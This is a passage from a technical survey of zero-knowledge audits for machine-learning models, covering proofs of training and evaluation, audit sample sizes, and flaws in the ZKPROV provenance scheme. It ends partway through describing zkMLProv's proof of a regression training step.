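Every membership proof described so far takes the auditor's decision to list a model as given. The auditor could make that decision by testing the weights directly, but a developer that hides its model from customers may not want to give an auditor a copy either. Zero-knowledge proofs let the auditor test the model without receiving the weights.

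The developer first commits to the weights and sends the auditor the commitment. It then proves that the model inside has some property, such as an error rate of at most 7% on a set of test questions. If the proof passes, the auditor signs the commitment or, in a registry, lists it. Write $h$ for the weights, $\rho$ for the random number in the commitment and $S$ for the test data. The developer proves that it knows a witness for

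$$\{(h, \rho) : com = \mathrm{Commit}(h; \rho) \;\wedge\; f(h, S) = 1\},$$

where $f$ is the auditor's test and equals 1 for a pass. The auditor sees $com$, $S$ and the proof.

### Proving the training or the score

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presented an early design, ZKAudit, which covers a model's training as well as the finished weights. The developer commits to every training example and takes the order of the examples from a public source of randomness, so that it cannot choose an order that plants hidden behaviour. Training changes the weights in many small steps, each calculated from a few examples, and the developer proves for every step that the new weights follow from the old ones and the committed examples. It then publishes a commitment to the final weights. Anyone can send an audit function, any calculation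 on the training data and the weights, and the developer returns the result with a proof that it is correct.

Proving the training accounts for most of the cost. For MobileNet v2, a small image classifier, proving one step on one image took between 47.5 and 328.3 seconds, depending on the numerical precision, and verifying the proof took about 10 milliseconds. Proving a whole training run cost as little as 282 dollars in cloud computing, for an accuracy within 1% of ordinary training. The audits that followed could be cheaper. Comparing 1,020 training images with a copyright holder's picture cost 108 dollars. It cost 42 cents to check, to within five percentage points, whether a film recommender ranks an item lower than it should, and 10.59 dollars to check to within one.

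ZKAudit, like proofs of training in general, does not protect against a developer that manipulates the training data. *ZKBoost* (2026), a system for models built from decision trees, defines the guarantee exactly. A prover that passes must know a dataset and the model that the training algorithm produces from it. The definition allows any dataset, so the auditor learns that the developer followed the training algorithm but nothing about the quality of the data.

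South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, left the training out and proved only the test score. The developer runs its model on each test question and makes a proof of inference whose public part contains the question, the answer and a hash of the weights. If the hash is the same in every proof, one model gave all the answers. The cost per answer depends on how much computation the model does:

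| Model | Parameters | Time to prove one output | Size of the proving key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer perceptron | 3,600 | 0.3 seconds | 14 MB |
| Small image network | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds | 390 MB |
| LSTM, an older kind of language model | 29,000 | 35 seconds | 4.1 GB |
| Image decoder | 1.07 million | 142 seconds | 16 GB |
| nanoGPT, a small transformer | 250,000 | 46 minutes | 219 GB |

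The image decoder has four times as many parameters as nanoGPT but takes a twentieth of the time to prove, because it does fewer operations. Verification always took under three seconds. South and colleagues found that the main limit on model size was the proving key, a file that the prover has to hold in memory. A language model also needs one proof for every token, the piece of text it produces at each step. Proving a 500-token answer from nanoGPT would take 16 days on one machine. Several machines could share the work, because the developer knows all the tokens before proving starts.

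The developer can hand over the proofs with all the answers, or make one more proof that checks them and reveals only the total score. Publishing the answers lets outsiders look later for patterns the auditor did not test, such as whether a face-recognition model does worse on some groups of people. They cannot do this with only the total. Publishing the answers also gives competitors material for training a copy.

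Neither design hides which entry a proof is about. South and colleagues put the hash of the weights in the public part, so a customer who received the proofs could find the matching entry. In a registry this is harmless as long as only the auditor receives the proofs. A developer that wanted to show them to customers would have to hide the hash, as with the proofs of inference described earlier. The proofs would still reveal the architecture, because in both systems each circuit fits only one architecture. If no two models on the list share an architecture, the circuit alone identifies the entry.

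Proving is now much faster, even for models thousands of times larger than nanoGPT. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also fixes the weights first, then runs the model forward to prove properties that the auditor chooses, so the amount of computation does not depend on how long the training took. The reported proving times are 41 to 59 seconds for language models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, with verification in under half a second. These figures come from benchmarks of individual operations and leave out any that the system does not cover, so a complete proof could take longer.

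### Fixing the model before drawing the test

South and colleagues warned in 2024 that a developer could fit a model to a known benchmark, pass every cryptographic check and still serve its users badly. At the security conference USENIX Security 2026, Luck and colleagues presented a certified model whose accuracy fell from over 99% on the audit data to under 30% on fresh data. They judged six of nine published schemes at least partly exposed, though for three of the six the verdict depends on details that the publications don't specify. ZKAudit and the design by South and colleagues were not among the nine.

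The proofs were sound but covered only the test data $S$, and a customer wants to know how the model does on other questions. Luck and colleagues therefore define security in terms of the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ from which the questions come. Let $\ell(h)$ be the model's true error rate on $\mathcal{D}$ and $\hat\ell_S(h)$ the error rate that the auditor measures on $S$. An auditor who wants a true error of at most $t$ cannot check this exactly with a finite sample, so the definition allows a margin $\delta$ and uses three thresholds:

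$$F:\ \ell(h) \le t, \qquad f:\ \hat\ell_S(h) \le t + \delta, \qquad \tilde F:\ \ell(h) \le t + 2\delta.$$

The auditor applies the test $f$, which a model that satisfies $F$ should pass. Anyone who relies on a pass may conclude $\tilde F$, which is slightly weaker than $F$.

An audit is secure under this definition if it meets four requirements. Honest developers with good models pass, except with a small probability. The commitment is binding. The auditor learns nothing about the model except that it has the audited property. The fourth requirement, which is new, is a version of knowledge soundness for the true error rate. It says that an extractor can obtain, from any developer that passes, a model that matches the commitment and satisfies $\tilde F$.

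The protocol that achieves this has three steps:

1. The developer sends a commitment to its model.
2. The auditor draws $n$ test items independently from $\mathcal{D}$ and sends them to the developer.
3. The developer proves in zero knowledge that the committed model passes $f$ on those items.

The developer sees the test items only after it can no longer change the model. The items are a random sample that did not influence its choice of model, so ordinary statistics apply.

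The theorem takes two error rates from the statistics. The probability that a model satisfying $F$ fails the test is at most $p_{fnr}$, and the probability that a model violating $\tilde F$ passes is at most $p_{fpr}$. If the proof system has knowledge error $\kappa$, the whole audit has knowledge error $\kappa + p_{fpr}$:

$$p_{ext} \ge p_{acc} - \kappa - p_{fpr}.$$

Here $p_{acc}$ is the probability that a developer passes, and $p_{ext}$ is the probability that the extractor gets from the developer either a model satisfying $\tilde F$ or two different openings of one commitment. If a developer has only a bad model and cannot break the commitment, $p_{ext}$ is close to zero, so the developer passes with probability at most about $\kappa + p_{fpr}$. In practice $\kappa$ is negligible and $p_{fpr}$ may be one in a thousand, so nearly all the remaining risk is that a bad model passes because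 of the sample drawn.

In the proof of the theorem, the extractor obtains a model from the developer, then reruns the developer with new test items until it obtains a second model. If the two models differ, the developer has opened one commitment in two ways, which the commitment's binding property rules out. If they are the same, the model has passed on items drawn after it was fixed, which a bad model does with probability at most $p_{fpr}$. The extractor needs about two runs on average.

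Luck and colleagues prove secrecy against an auditor who follows the protocol, though a proof system that withstands dishonest verifiers would extend the guarantee to auditors who don't. The guarantee also strictly requires $p_{fnr}$ to be negligible. If an honest developer fails one audit in a thousand, the auditor learns something about the model from that failure.

The repair needs no new cryptography, because any sound proof system can fill the third step. Luck and colleagues conclude that three of the exposed schemes can fill it with little change: one for decision trees, one for image networks and one for support vector machines, an older kind of classifier. The scheme by Kang and colleagues (2022), one of the three that held up, already had the right order. The developer commits to its model and the client to its test set, both pay a deposit, and the client then reveals the test set.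 A developer that cannot prove the promised accuracy loses its deposit. ZKAudit also follows this order if the user puts newly drawn test items into the audit function, since the developer has already published its commitments by then. The design by South and colleagues, which proves a score on a public benchmark, would need new questions after the developer publishes the hash of its weights.

### How many test items an audit needs

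For error rates, both $p_{fnr}$ and $p_{fpr}$ follow from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent draws can stray from the true average:

$$\Pr\big[\,|\hat\ell_S(h) - \ell(h)| \ge \delta\,\big] \le 2e^{-2n\delta^2}.$$

To keep this below a chosen probability $p$, the auditor needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/p)}{2\delta^2}.$$

Suppose the auditor wants to admit models with a true error of up to 5%, allows a margin of two percentage points and accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance of a wrong result. Then $n \ge 7.601 / 0.0008$, which is 9,502 test items. A model passes if it gets at most 7% of them wrong, or 665 items. Customers may conclude that a model that passed has a true error of at most 9%. With the same $t$ and $p$, other margins give:

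| Margin $\delta$ | Pass mark | Guaranteed true error | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 9% | 13% | 2,376 |
| 2 points | 7% | 9% | 9,502 |
| 1 point | 6% | 7% | 38,005 |
| 0.5 points | 5.5% | 6% | 152,019 |

Halving the margin quadruples the sample size, but reducing the probability of a wrong result increases it much less. With a margin of two points, lowering that probability from one in a thousand to one in a million raises the sample size only to 18,136.

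Hoeffding's inequality holds for any error rate, so it gives a larger sample than necessary when errors are rare. An exact binomial calculation shows that about 1,600 items, with a pass mark of 108 wrong answers, would separate a model with 5% errors from one with 9% as reliably as the 9,502 items from Hoeffding's inequality. The developer has to prove every answer. At nanoGPT's proving speed in the 2024 experiments, with one-token answers, 9,502 proofs would take about ten months on one machine, and 1,600 would take just over seven weeks.

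Testing for fairness takes more data. Demographic parity, one common measure, compares the share of positive decisions in two groups, so the auditor has to estimate both shares. The bound on the chance of a wrong result becomes $4e^{-2n_{\min}\delta^2}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the number of test items from the smaller group, and the audit guarantees only that the gap is under $t + 4\delta$, where $t$ is the intended limit. With a margin $\delta$ of two points and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a wrong result, the auditor needs 10,368 items from the smaller group. If that group makes up a tenth of the population, the auditor has to draw about 104,000 items in all. With an intended limit of 5 points, the audit then guarantees only that the gap is under 13 points.

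The one-in-a-thousand chance applies to each attempt. A developer that submitted a bad model a thousand times would have a 63% chance of getting it through at least once. The auditor could not recognise the model, because each new commitment looks random. The auditor therefore has to limit the number of attempts per developer and divide the permitted error among them. To keep the combined risk of ten attempts at one in a thousand, each audit needs 12,380 items instead of 9,502.

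### Why the auditor cannot reuse its test data

The second step of the protocol reveals the test items to the developer. Any model the developer finishes afterwards could depend on them, so the guarantee does not cover it. The developer may also pass the items on to others. Luck and colleagues conclude that an audit is unlikely to be secure if it uses public test data or reuses data that the developer has largely learned.

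If every model needed its own sample, a registry of 20 models would use about 190,000 test items, and each new version of a model would need another 9,502. For a medical tool, a doctor might have to supply the right answer to each item. The auditor can avoid most of this work by setting a common deadline. If all developers commit to their models by the last day of the quarter, the auditor can draw one sample the next day and use it for every model, because no developer saw the sample before committing. Quarterly deadlines also suit a registry that adds entries in batches to protect anonymity.

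Another way is to hide the test data from the developer. The developer and the auditor could compute the score with secure multi-party computation, which hides each side's input from the other, but this takes more computing resources than a proof. *Attestable Audits* (2025) instead has them load the model and the test data into a protected part of a processor, which runs the test and signs the result together with hashes of the weights and the code. The developer sees the score but not the test data, so the auditor can use the same data for longer, although every score still reveals a little about it. However, everyone has to trust the chip and its manufacturer.

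Some audits use no test data. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026), in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, measure how much a model's error on its training data rises when they repeatedly nudge its weights in small random steps. Models that stay stable tend to do better on new data, but this is an observed pattern with no counterpart to $p_{fpr}$. For an image network called VGG-11, proving the measurement took 89 minutes, while Tan and colleagues estimate that proving every training step would take 118,671 hours, more than 13 years. The method also assumes that someone has authenticated the training data, so it needs a separate proof of where the data came from.

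*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents PANDA, a system that proves a committed model gives the same classification for every input within a set distance of a given input, which no finite test could establish. The paper's example is a hospital model whose risk rating should not change because of a typing error in a patient's symptoms. The prover calculates linear upper and lower bounds on each layer's output for any input in that region, and checks that the chosen class still scores highest in the worst case. Finding good bounds takes a long search, but the prover can do this outside the proof and prove only that the bounds are valid. For a network with 2.9 million parameters, proving took five minutes and verification ten seconds.

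This guarantee holds for one starting input. To claim that a model is stable for most patients, the auditor would have to draw starting inputs after the developer commits, and the sample sizes above would apply again. At five minutes each, 9,502 proofs would take 33 days.

Neither sampling nor proofs of this kind yet cover every property. For example, a claim that training protected the privacy of the people in the data depends on the training data, which the developer chooses. Luck and colleagues leave open how to certify such claims securely.

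### What a hidden entry takes from its audit

A membership proof establishes no more about a model than the audit did. If the auditor drew 9,502 clinical questions in English, a hospital that sees a valid proof may conclude that the listed model had a true error of at most 9% on questions of that kind. The hospital learns nothing about the model's error on questions in Polish, or on dosage advice if the sample contained none.

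With an open registry, the hospital could look up the entry and read what the auditor tested. When the entry is hidden, the hospital can't do this, so, as with hidden auditors, it can assume only the narrowest scope and the loosest threshold on the list.

The auditor can restore some of this by putting a record of the audit into each entry. Let $a$ be the record, which states the kind of questions, the number of test items, the guaranteed error and an expiry date. The developer then proves that it knows $com$, $a$, $k$, $s$ and $\pi$ such that

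$$\mathrm{Path}\big(H(com \,\|\, a \,\|\, pk \,\|\, s),\, \pi\big) = R \;\wedge\; q(a) = 1,$$

where $q$ is the customer's requirement, for example "clinical questions, true error at most 9%", and, as before, $pk$ follows from the private key $k$. The record itself stays secret. If five of 20 entries meet the requirement, the developer is hidden among five. Invented requirements could expose the entry in the same way as invented block lists, so the auditor should publish a few fixed levels and developers should answer no other questions.

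Separate lists for each standard give the same result with a simpler circuit, because the hospital can tell from the root what the auditor tested. They also separate old entries from new ones when an auditor adopts the repair and switches from public benchmarks to fresh data. On a single list, the proofs for both would look the same. The auditor should retest the old models or move them to a list whose name makes clear how it tested them.

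If the proofs are non-interactive, customers can also check the audits themselves. The auditor can publish the commitment, test data and proof for every entry, and the hospital can verify all 20 audits without knowing which one concerns its supplier. The hospital then no longer has to trust the auditor to have checked the proofs, but it still has to trust that the auditor drew the data fairly and only after receiving each commitment. The auditor could reduce that remaining trust by publishing the commitments before the draw and using a public source of randomness to select the items from a pool it has already committed to. However, the published proofs reveal the architecture of every listed model. A hospital that can guess its tool's architecture, perhaps from the tool's speed, could use the proofs to identify the entry.

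## ZKPROV: tying a model to a dataset signed by an authority

A model's score on fresh test questions shows how often it errs, but not which data it was trained on. The training data matters when patients have agreed to only one use of their records, or when a regulator has approved only some collections of records. *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) presents a system for these cases. An authority, such as a healthcare institution that owns patient records, signs a short description of each approved dataset. A company fine-tunes its language model (trains it further) on one of these datasets and attaches a proof to each answer the model gives. The proof is supposed to show that the answer came from a model trained on an approved dataset, without revealing which dataset.

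Unlike ZKAudit, ZKPROV hides the entry, and its signature check does prove membership. But the link between the hidden dataset and the model is much weaker than the paper claims.

### From the signed dataset to the inner products

The authority arranges the records of each dataset in a Reckle tree, a variant of the Merkle tree that makes it quick to update proofs about many records at once. It then writes the metadata

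$$m = (R_D,\ \text{attributes},\ \text{identifier}),$$

where $R_D$ is the root of the dataset's tree and the attributes are labels such as "cancer", "female" and "age 65+". It signs $m$ and sends the company, which the paper calls the provider, the signature $\sigma$ along with the metadata, the tree and the dataset itself.

The provider checks the signature and fine-tunes a base model with weights $W_0$ on the dataset, producing weights $W$. If it has several datasets, it fine-tunes a separate model on each. For every layer $j$, it calculates the weight difference $\Delta_j = W_j - W_{0,j}$. It publishes commitments to the metadata, the signature, the weight differences and the base weights.

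Each commitment contains a random number. Write $r_m$ for the one in the commitment to the metadata and $r_\sigma$ for the one in the commitment to the signature. The provider hashes these two numbers into a seed and stretches the seed into a challenge vector $v_j$, which has one number for each weight in layer $j$. Leaving out some fixed labels, the calculation is

$$\text{seed} = H(r_\sigma \,\|\, r_m), \qquad v_j = H(\text{seed} \,\|\, j), \qquad B_j = \langle \Delta_j, v_j\rangle = \sum_k \Delta_{j,k}\, v_{j,k}.$$

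The inner product $B_j$ reduces a layer of any size to one number, and the provider commits to that number too.

Take a layer with three weights, 0.510, −0.200 and 0.047, which fine-tuning changes to 0.512, −0.201 and 0.050. Circuits work with whole numbers, so the provider multiplies the differences by a thousand and gets $\Delta = (2, -1, 3)$. If the challenge vector is $(4, 5, 1)$, the inner product is

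$$2 \cdot 4 + (-1) \cdot 5 + 3 \cdot 1 = 6.$$

ZKPROV does this arithmetic modulo a prime of about $2^{254}$. For the example, 101 will do.

### The four proofs

When a user sends a prompt $p$, the provider picks the dataset whose attributes fit the prompt best and writes an answer $r$ with the model fine-tuned on it. It then computes a transcript $\tau = H(C_m \,\|\, p \,\|\, r)$, where $C_m$ is the commitment to the metadata, and makes four proofs:

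1. The signature proof shows that the provider knows metadata and a signature that open the two commitments, and that the signature is valid under the authority's public key.
2. The inner-product proof shows, for every layer, that $v_j$ follows from $r_m$ and $r_\sigma$, and that the committed $B_j$ equals $\langle \Delta_j, v_j\rangle$.
3. The weight proof shows that $\Delta_j = W_j - W_{0,j}$ for every layer.
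4. The transcript proof shows that the provider can open $C_m$ and that $\tau$ is the hash of $C_m$, the prompt and the answer.

The inner-product proof and the weight proof each cover many layers. To keep them short, the provider uses a folding scheme, which merges the claims about two layers into one by adding them with a random multiplier. The provider repeats this until one claim remains and proves only that one.

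The signature proof hides the metadata in the same way as the signed entries described earlier.

### A provider that never used the dataset

A provider could receive a signed dataset of cancer records, never open it, and fine-tune its model on text from internet forums instead. It could still make all four proofs, and every statement in them would be true.

The authority signed the metadata, so the signature proof passes. For the inner-product proof, suppose training on the forum text changed the three weights by $(-3, 2, 1)$. With the same challenge vector, the inner product is $-12 + 10 + 1 = -1$, which is 100 modulo 101. The provider commits to 100 and proves that it did the sum correctly. The user cannot tell that the cancer records would have given 6, because ZKPROV never compares $B_j$ with anything. A provider that skips fine-tuning has $\Delta = (0, 0, 0)$ and an inner product of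 0, and it also passes.

The weight proof adds nothing because the provider publishes commitments to the base weights $W_0$ and the differences $\Delta$, but not to the new weights $W$. For any committed $\Delta$, the provider can satisfy the equation by setting $W = W_0 + \Delta$.

The transcript proof does not involve the model. The prompt, the answer and $C_m$ are public, so the user can compute $\tau$, and does so as part of verification. A provider could write the answer by hand or buy it from a competitor, then hash it in the same way. None of the proofs check that the provider chose a dataset relevant to the prompt either, so the answer to a question about cancer could come with a valid proof about a dataset of heart patients.

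None of the four proofs covers the training or the computation of the answer. They don't cover the records either, because no proof opens the tree under $R_D$. A firm that obtained only the metadata and the signature, which is short and easy to copy, could make the proofs without seeing any records. A registry could prevent this by including the provider's public key in what the authority signs.

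Only the random numbers $r_m$ and $r_\sigma$ connect the dataset to the weights, and the provider draws both. The formula for the challenge vectors contains neither the metadata nor the authority's signature, so anyone can pick two numbers and compute the vectors, although Namazi and colleagues argue that only someone with the signature can predict them. Their soundness proof uses a different formula, which hashes commitments to the two numbers. That would not help either, because the provider chooses those too.

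Inner products with random vectors are useful for comparing two long vectors with little computation. If a separate proof of training produced its own commitment to the weight differences, comparing inner products with a random $v$ would show whether the two commitments contain the same vector. Two different vectors give the same inner product with probability $1/101$ in the example and about $2^{-254}$ in the real field. This works only if nobody knows $v$ before both vectors are fixed. Someone who knows that $v = (4, 5, 1)$ can replace $(2, -1, 3)$ with $(1, 0, 2)$, which also gives 6. Hashing the commitment to the weight differences into the seed would prevent this, but ZKPROV would still need a second vector to compare with the first.

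### What counts as a forgery

Namazi and colleagues define soundness through a game in which a dishonest provider can ask for the authority's signature on any metadata it chooses, and then produces a proof. The provider wins if the proof passes and contains a signature on metadata that the authority never signed. The provider with the unopened cancer records does not win, because its signature is genuine, so it counts as honest under this definition.

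ZKPROV's theorem holds for this game, provided that the signatures, the commitments and the proof system are secure. A provider without a signature cannot pass. The argument also rules out false inner products, false weight differences and false transcripts, but the cheating provider does not need these because its true values pass.

The paper names a stronger property that a user would want, dataset exposure binding, under which a valid proof implies that the authorised dataset influenced the model. Namazi and colleagues count it as part of soundness and do not define or prove it separately, although the game they define does not involve the model's weights. In a suitable game, the provider would win if its proof passed but the committed weights were not what fine-tuning on the signed dataset produces. A provider that did no fine-tuning would win this game against ZKPROV.

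In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud define a "Proof-of-Training-Data" as any protocol that lets a trainer convince a verifier of which data produced a set of weights. ZKPROV does not meet this standard, because the same proof passes whichever data produced the weights. Evidence that the approved records were used would not be enough either, since the trainer could have mixed in others.

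The base model raises the same difficulty even for an honest provider. Namazi and colleagues want healthcare answers to come only from approved data. But base models such as LLaMA-3.1-8B, which they used in their experiment, are trained on an enormous amount of other text before fine-tuning, and no proof about the fine-tuning can change that.

### What the answers give away

Namazi and colleagues define privacy with a guessing game like the one Bak uses for hidden issuers. A curious user chooses two datasets, their metadata, the base model, the training settings and a prompt. A referee tosses a coin to pick one of the datasets, fine-tunes the base model on it, and gives the user the model's answer with its commitments and proof. The user then tries to guess which dataset the referee used.

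The proof replaces parts of what the user sees with values that do not depend on the coin. It swaps the real proofs for simulated ones and then the commitments for random points, and the user cannot notice either change. Only the answer $r$ remains, and it does depend on the coin. The argument then relies on a "semantic similarity requirement" that the two datasets should lead to similar answers, but the definition of the game contains no such requirement.

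Without this requirement, the theorem is false. A user can choose one dataset in which a drug works and another in which it does not, then ask whether the drug works, and the answer will always identify the dataset. Adding the requirement to the definition would not be enough, because two answers can mean the same thing but be worded differently. The user knows both datasets, the base model and the settings, so it can fine-tune the base model on each dataset and check which resulting model is more likely to have produced that exact answer.

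ZKPROV can still make a weaker claim, that its proofs and commitments reveal nothing beyond what the answer already reveals. Cryptography can't offer more than that, and the guarantee would be useful to a provider whose answers reveal little about the dataset. Such answers may be rare. In ZKPROV's own example, a user asks for the life expectancy of patients diagnosed with breast cancer in one hospital between 1985 and 2025, and anyone who reads the question can guess the dataset.

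The provider makes this worse by choosing a dataset whose attributes match the prompt's, because a user could do the same matching if the authority published the attributes. If no dataset fits well enough, the system returns an empty result, and the user learns that the provider has nothing on that topic. The provider also makes its commitments only once, during setup, so every answer from the same dataset comes with the same $C_m$, and a user can group the answers by commitment. Making fresh commitments for each answer, as a developer should for each customer of a registry, would add little work, since the provider already makes all four proofs anew each time.

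The paper also defines its commitment scheme without a random number, although the protocol passes one to it and the theorem assumes perfect hiding. If an engineer implemented the definition as written, users could test guesses from known metadata against the commitments to find a match, as they can with unsalted digests.

The authority is better placed than any user to identify the provider's dataset, because it knows which datasets it sent to that provider. For the authority, the provider's anonymity set contains only those datasets, however many others it has signed.

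### The experiment

Namazi and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B, an open-weight Meta model with about eight billion weights, on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with yes-or-no decisions and longer explanations. They trained for three passes over 800 examples in batches of eight, and kept 100 examples for validation and 100 for testing. They ran the proofs on a MacBook Air with an M4 chip and 16 GB of memory. The protocol specifies a folding scheme called HyperNova, but the implementation uses its predecessor, Nova.

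They report the times in two tables, one for models with more layers and one for providers with more datasets. Apart from the labels and the constraint counts, the two tables in the June 2025 paper are identical to the hundredth of a millisecond:

| Prover's time | Verifier's time | Layers, with one dataset | Datasets, with eight layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 843.06 ms | 427.64 ms | 8 | 1 |
| 1,128.70 ms | 727.44 ms | 16 | 2 |
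| 1,450.20 ms | 1,055.40 ms | 32 | 3 |

The top row should match in both tables, since it covers one dataset and eight layers in each. The other two rows also match, though they describe different experiments, and separate runs would not agree so exactly. At least one table must have wrong figures or labels, and nothing in the paper shows which.

The paper's explanations do not fit its tables well. It calls the growth with layers sublinear but gives it as $n \log n$, which grows faster than $n$. It also reports that the prover's time grows faster than the number of datasets, but in the table three datasets take only 1.72 times as long as one. According to the protocol description, verification time does not depend on the number of layers, but the measured time rises by a factor of 2.47 between 8 and 32 layers. A third table, which compares ZKPROV with other systems, gives 122,187 ms for the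 prover and 1,498 ms for the verifier. The paper does not explain why that proving time is 84 times the longest one in the other tables.

More seriously, the circuit that Namazi and colleagues timed seems to leave out much of the calculation the protocol describes. The test with several datasets uses 800,000 parameters per dataset, spread over eight layers. In this type of circuit, every product of two secret numbers needs its own constraint, so the inner products alone would need 800,000 constraints per dataset. The paper reports about 10,000 for one dataset. Even if that count covers a single layer, eight layers would need only 80,000. The 800,000 parameters are also a ten-thousandth of the whole model, so the times would be a poor guide for a provider whose fine-tuning changed all eight billion weights.

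The experiment measured only speed. It did not test whether a model trained on something else, such as the unmodified LLaMA, could pass, which would have exposed the problem immediately.

### The limits in the paper, and a cheaper way to tie the model

Namazi and colleagues acknowledge some of these gaps. They describe ZKPROV as a complement to systems that check computations, and propose combining it with a proof of training such as Kaizen and a proof of inference such as TeleSparse. They also note that it has no formal protection against a user who learns about the data from the answers to many questions, and suggest adding differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect a model's output. This would protect individual patients but do little to hide which dataset the provider used, because the limit weakens with every record in which two datasets differ, and two approved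 datasets may have no records in common.

The ZKPROV paper also says that the provider must make new commitments whenever a dataset changes, that the system does not cover models that look up documents while answering, and that proofs take a lot of computation as the number of datasets grows. It describes the complexity of the implementation as a risk in itself and calls for tools to formally verify the implementation.

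The paper presents adding patient records without retraining the model as an advantage of Reckle trees. But the new records change the root, so the authority signs new metadata, and the provider can attach that signature to a model that was not trained on those records. Removing records matters more to patients. If someone withdraws consent and the authority signs a new version without that person's record, the old signature still passes, because the metadata contain no date and the protocol has no revocation check.

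To support the claim that ZKPROV makes, a proof would have to establish four things about the secret values:

$$\mathrm{Ver}(pk_A, m, \sigma) = 1, \quad \mathrm{Root}(D) = R_D, \quad W = \mathrm{FineTune}(D, W_0, h), \quad r = \mathrm{LLM}(W, p),$$

where $pk_A$ is the authority's public key and $h$ contains the training settings and the order of the examples. ZKPROV proves the signature equation and none of the others. The fine-tuning equation is by far the most expensive. Even the small job in the experiment took 300 training steps, and a proof would have to follow 2,400 examples forwards and backwards through eight billion weights.

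A registry could use a method that takes less computation, because ZKPROV already assumes an honest authority that owns the data. The authority could run the fine-tuning itself and sign the metadata together with a commitment to the finished weights. The existing signature proof would then tie a hidden dataset to a particular model, if it were extended to show that the weights in the provider's own fresh commitment are the ones in the signed entry. The provider would still need a proof of inference for each answer, but not the inner products or the weight proof. The patient records would never leave the authority. The authority would see the provider's base model, which is harmless if the model is public, as LLaMA is. A provider with a secret base model could have the training done inside a protected processor of the kind that *Attestable Audits* uses for tests, and the chip would sign the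 link between data and weights instead of the authority.

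## zkMLProv: checking training records against a private list

*Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, proposes zkMLProv, a protocol for checking training records against a list that is secret, unlike a public registry. For example, a bank whose customer records were stolen might suspect that a lender trained a credit-scoring model on them. Giving all the records to an auditor would expose the customers again and might itself breach European data protection law. With zkMLProv, the bank commits to its records, the lender proves that its model results from training on committed data, and the auditor learns which training records are on the bank's list without seeing any record.

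### Proving presence and absence on a secret list

The bank's list is a zero-knowledge set, a construction that Micali, Rabin and Kilian introduced in *Zero-Knowledge Sets* (2003). The list's holder publishes one short commitment and can then prove, for any item, that it is on the list or that it is not. Proving absence is harder. The holder could prove that the item differs from each entry in turn, but the length of that proof would reveal an upper limit on the list's size.

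The construction uses a binary tree far too large for anyone to fill in. In zkMLProv it has 128 levels. A hash of each item determines its leaf, and the holder computes only the paths from the root to its entries and the nodes that branch directly off those paths. Each node $v$ has a Pedersen commitment with its own second base point $H_v$:

$$C_v = m_v G + r_v H_v.$$

At a leaf, the message $m_v$ is a hash of the entry's value, or 0 if the leaf is empty. At an inner node, it is a hash of the two children's commitments and base points. The holder publishes the root's commitment and base point.

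On the path to an entry, the holder sets $H_v = e_vH$ for a random $e_v$. Nobody knows which multiple of $G$ equals $H$, so the commitment $C_v$ is binding. On a node with no entries below it, the holder sets $H_v = e_vG$, which makes the commitment a fake that the holder can open to any message. For example, with $e_v = 5$, $r_v = 7$ and message 0, the commitment is $35G$. The holder can also open it to the message 20 with the random number 3, because $20G + 3 \cdot 5G = 35G$. An outsider cannot tell genuine and fake commitments apart.

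To prove that an item is on the list, the holder opens every commitment between its leaf and the root and reveals each $e_v$, which shows that all the commitments are genuine.

As an example of proving absence, suppose a three-level tree has one entry, at leaf 010, where 0 means left and 1 means right. The root and nodes 0, 01 and 010 have genuine commitments, and their siblings 1, 00 and 011 have fake ones. Someone then asks about an item that belongs at leaf 110. Opening node 1 to the message 0 would prove absence, but it would also reveal that half the tree is empty. So the holder adds nodes 10, 11, 110 and 111 with fake commitments, puts 0 in leaf 110, computes the hashes upwards, and reopens node 1 to the hash of its new children. The verifier receives a full three-level path ending in 0, without the values $e_v$, and cannot tell where the genuine commitments stop.

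Every proof therefore has the same length, and ten proofs of presence reveal only that the list has at least ten entries. An ordinary sparse Merkle tree, such as one used for a revocation block list, would reveal more because its empty branches have well-known hashes. If the holder showed an open path through a list of a million entries, the empty branches would begin after about twenty levels and reveal the list's size.

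The holder cannot use the fakes to prove the same item both present and absent. The two proofs start from the same root and end in different messages, so somewhere on the way down either two different pairs of children have the same hash or the holder has opened one commitment to two messages. Opening a commitment to two messages reveals the number linking $H_v$ to $G$, and the proof of presence reveals the number linking $H_v$ to $H$. Together they give the number linking $G$ to $H$, which nobody can find.

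### The bank's records and the trainer's

In zkMLProv, each entry stands for one customer record with $d$ features, such as age and credit limit, and a label for whether the customer defaulted. The bank finds the polynomial of degree $d$ whose values at $0, 1, \dots, d$ are the features and the label, and commits to it at a secret point $\tau$, as Caulk does with its table. The resulting 48-byte commitment goes into the zero-knowledge set.

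Before training, the trainer publishes the same kind of commitment for each of its own records, plus one for each column of its data. The record commitments use no random number, so the bank and the trainer get the same point for the same record without exchanging anything. The bank reads the trainer's points, makes a proof of presence or absence for each one, and sends the proofs to the auditor.

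A bank that published its list after seeing the trainer's points could copy them all into the list and appear to prove that every training record was its own. Sharma has both parties publish on a public ledger, where the dates would show that the bank published late. The trainer also has to commit before training starts, so the protocol cannot help with a model that a thief has already trained in private.

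Without the random number, anyone can test guesses against the published points, as with unsalted digests. Sharma considers this a real concern when the features have few possible values. The matching is also exact, so a thief who adds a year to every customer's age changes every point, and the bank can then only prove, correctly, that none of them is on its list. Points could also fail to match by accident, because the features are first scaled to between −1 and 1, and a bank and a trainer that scale by different ranges would get different points for the same customer.

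### Proving one step of training

The protocol covers linear and logistic regression, simple models that multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. In each step of training, the trainer moves every weight by a small multiple of its gradient. For feature $j$ this is

$$g_j = \sum_i s_i\,\varepsilon_i\,x_{ij},$$

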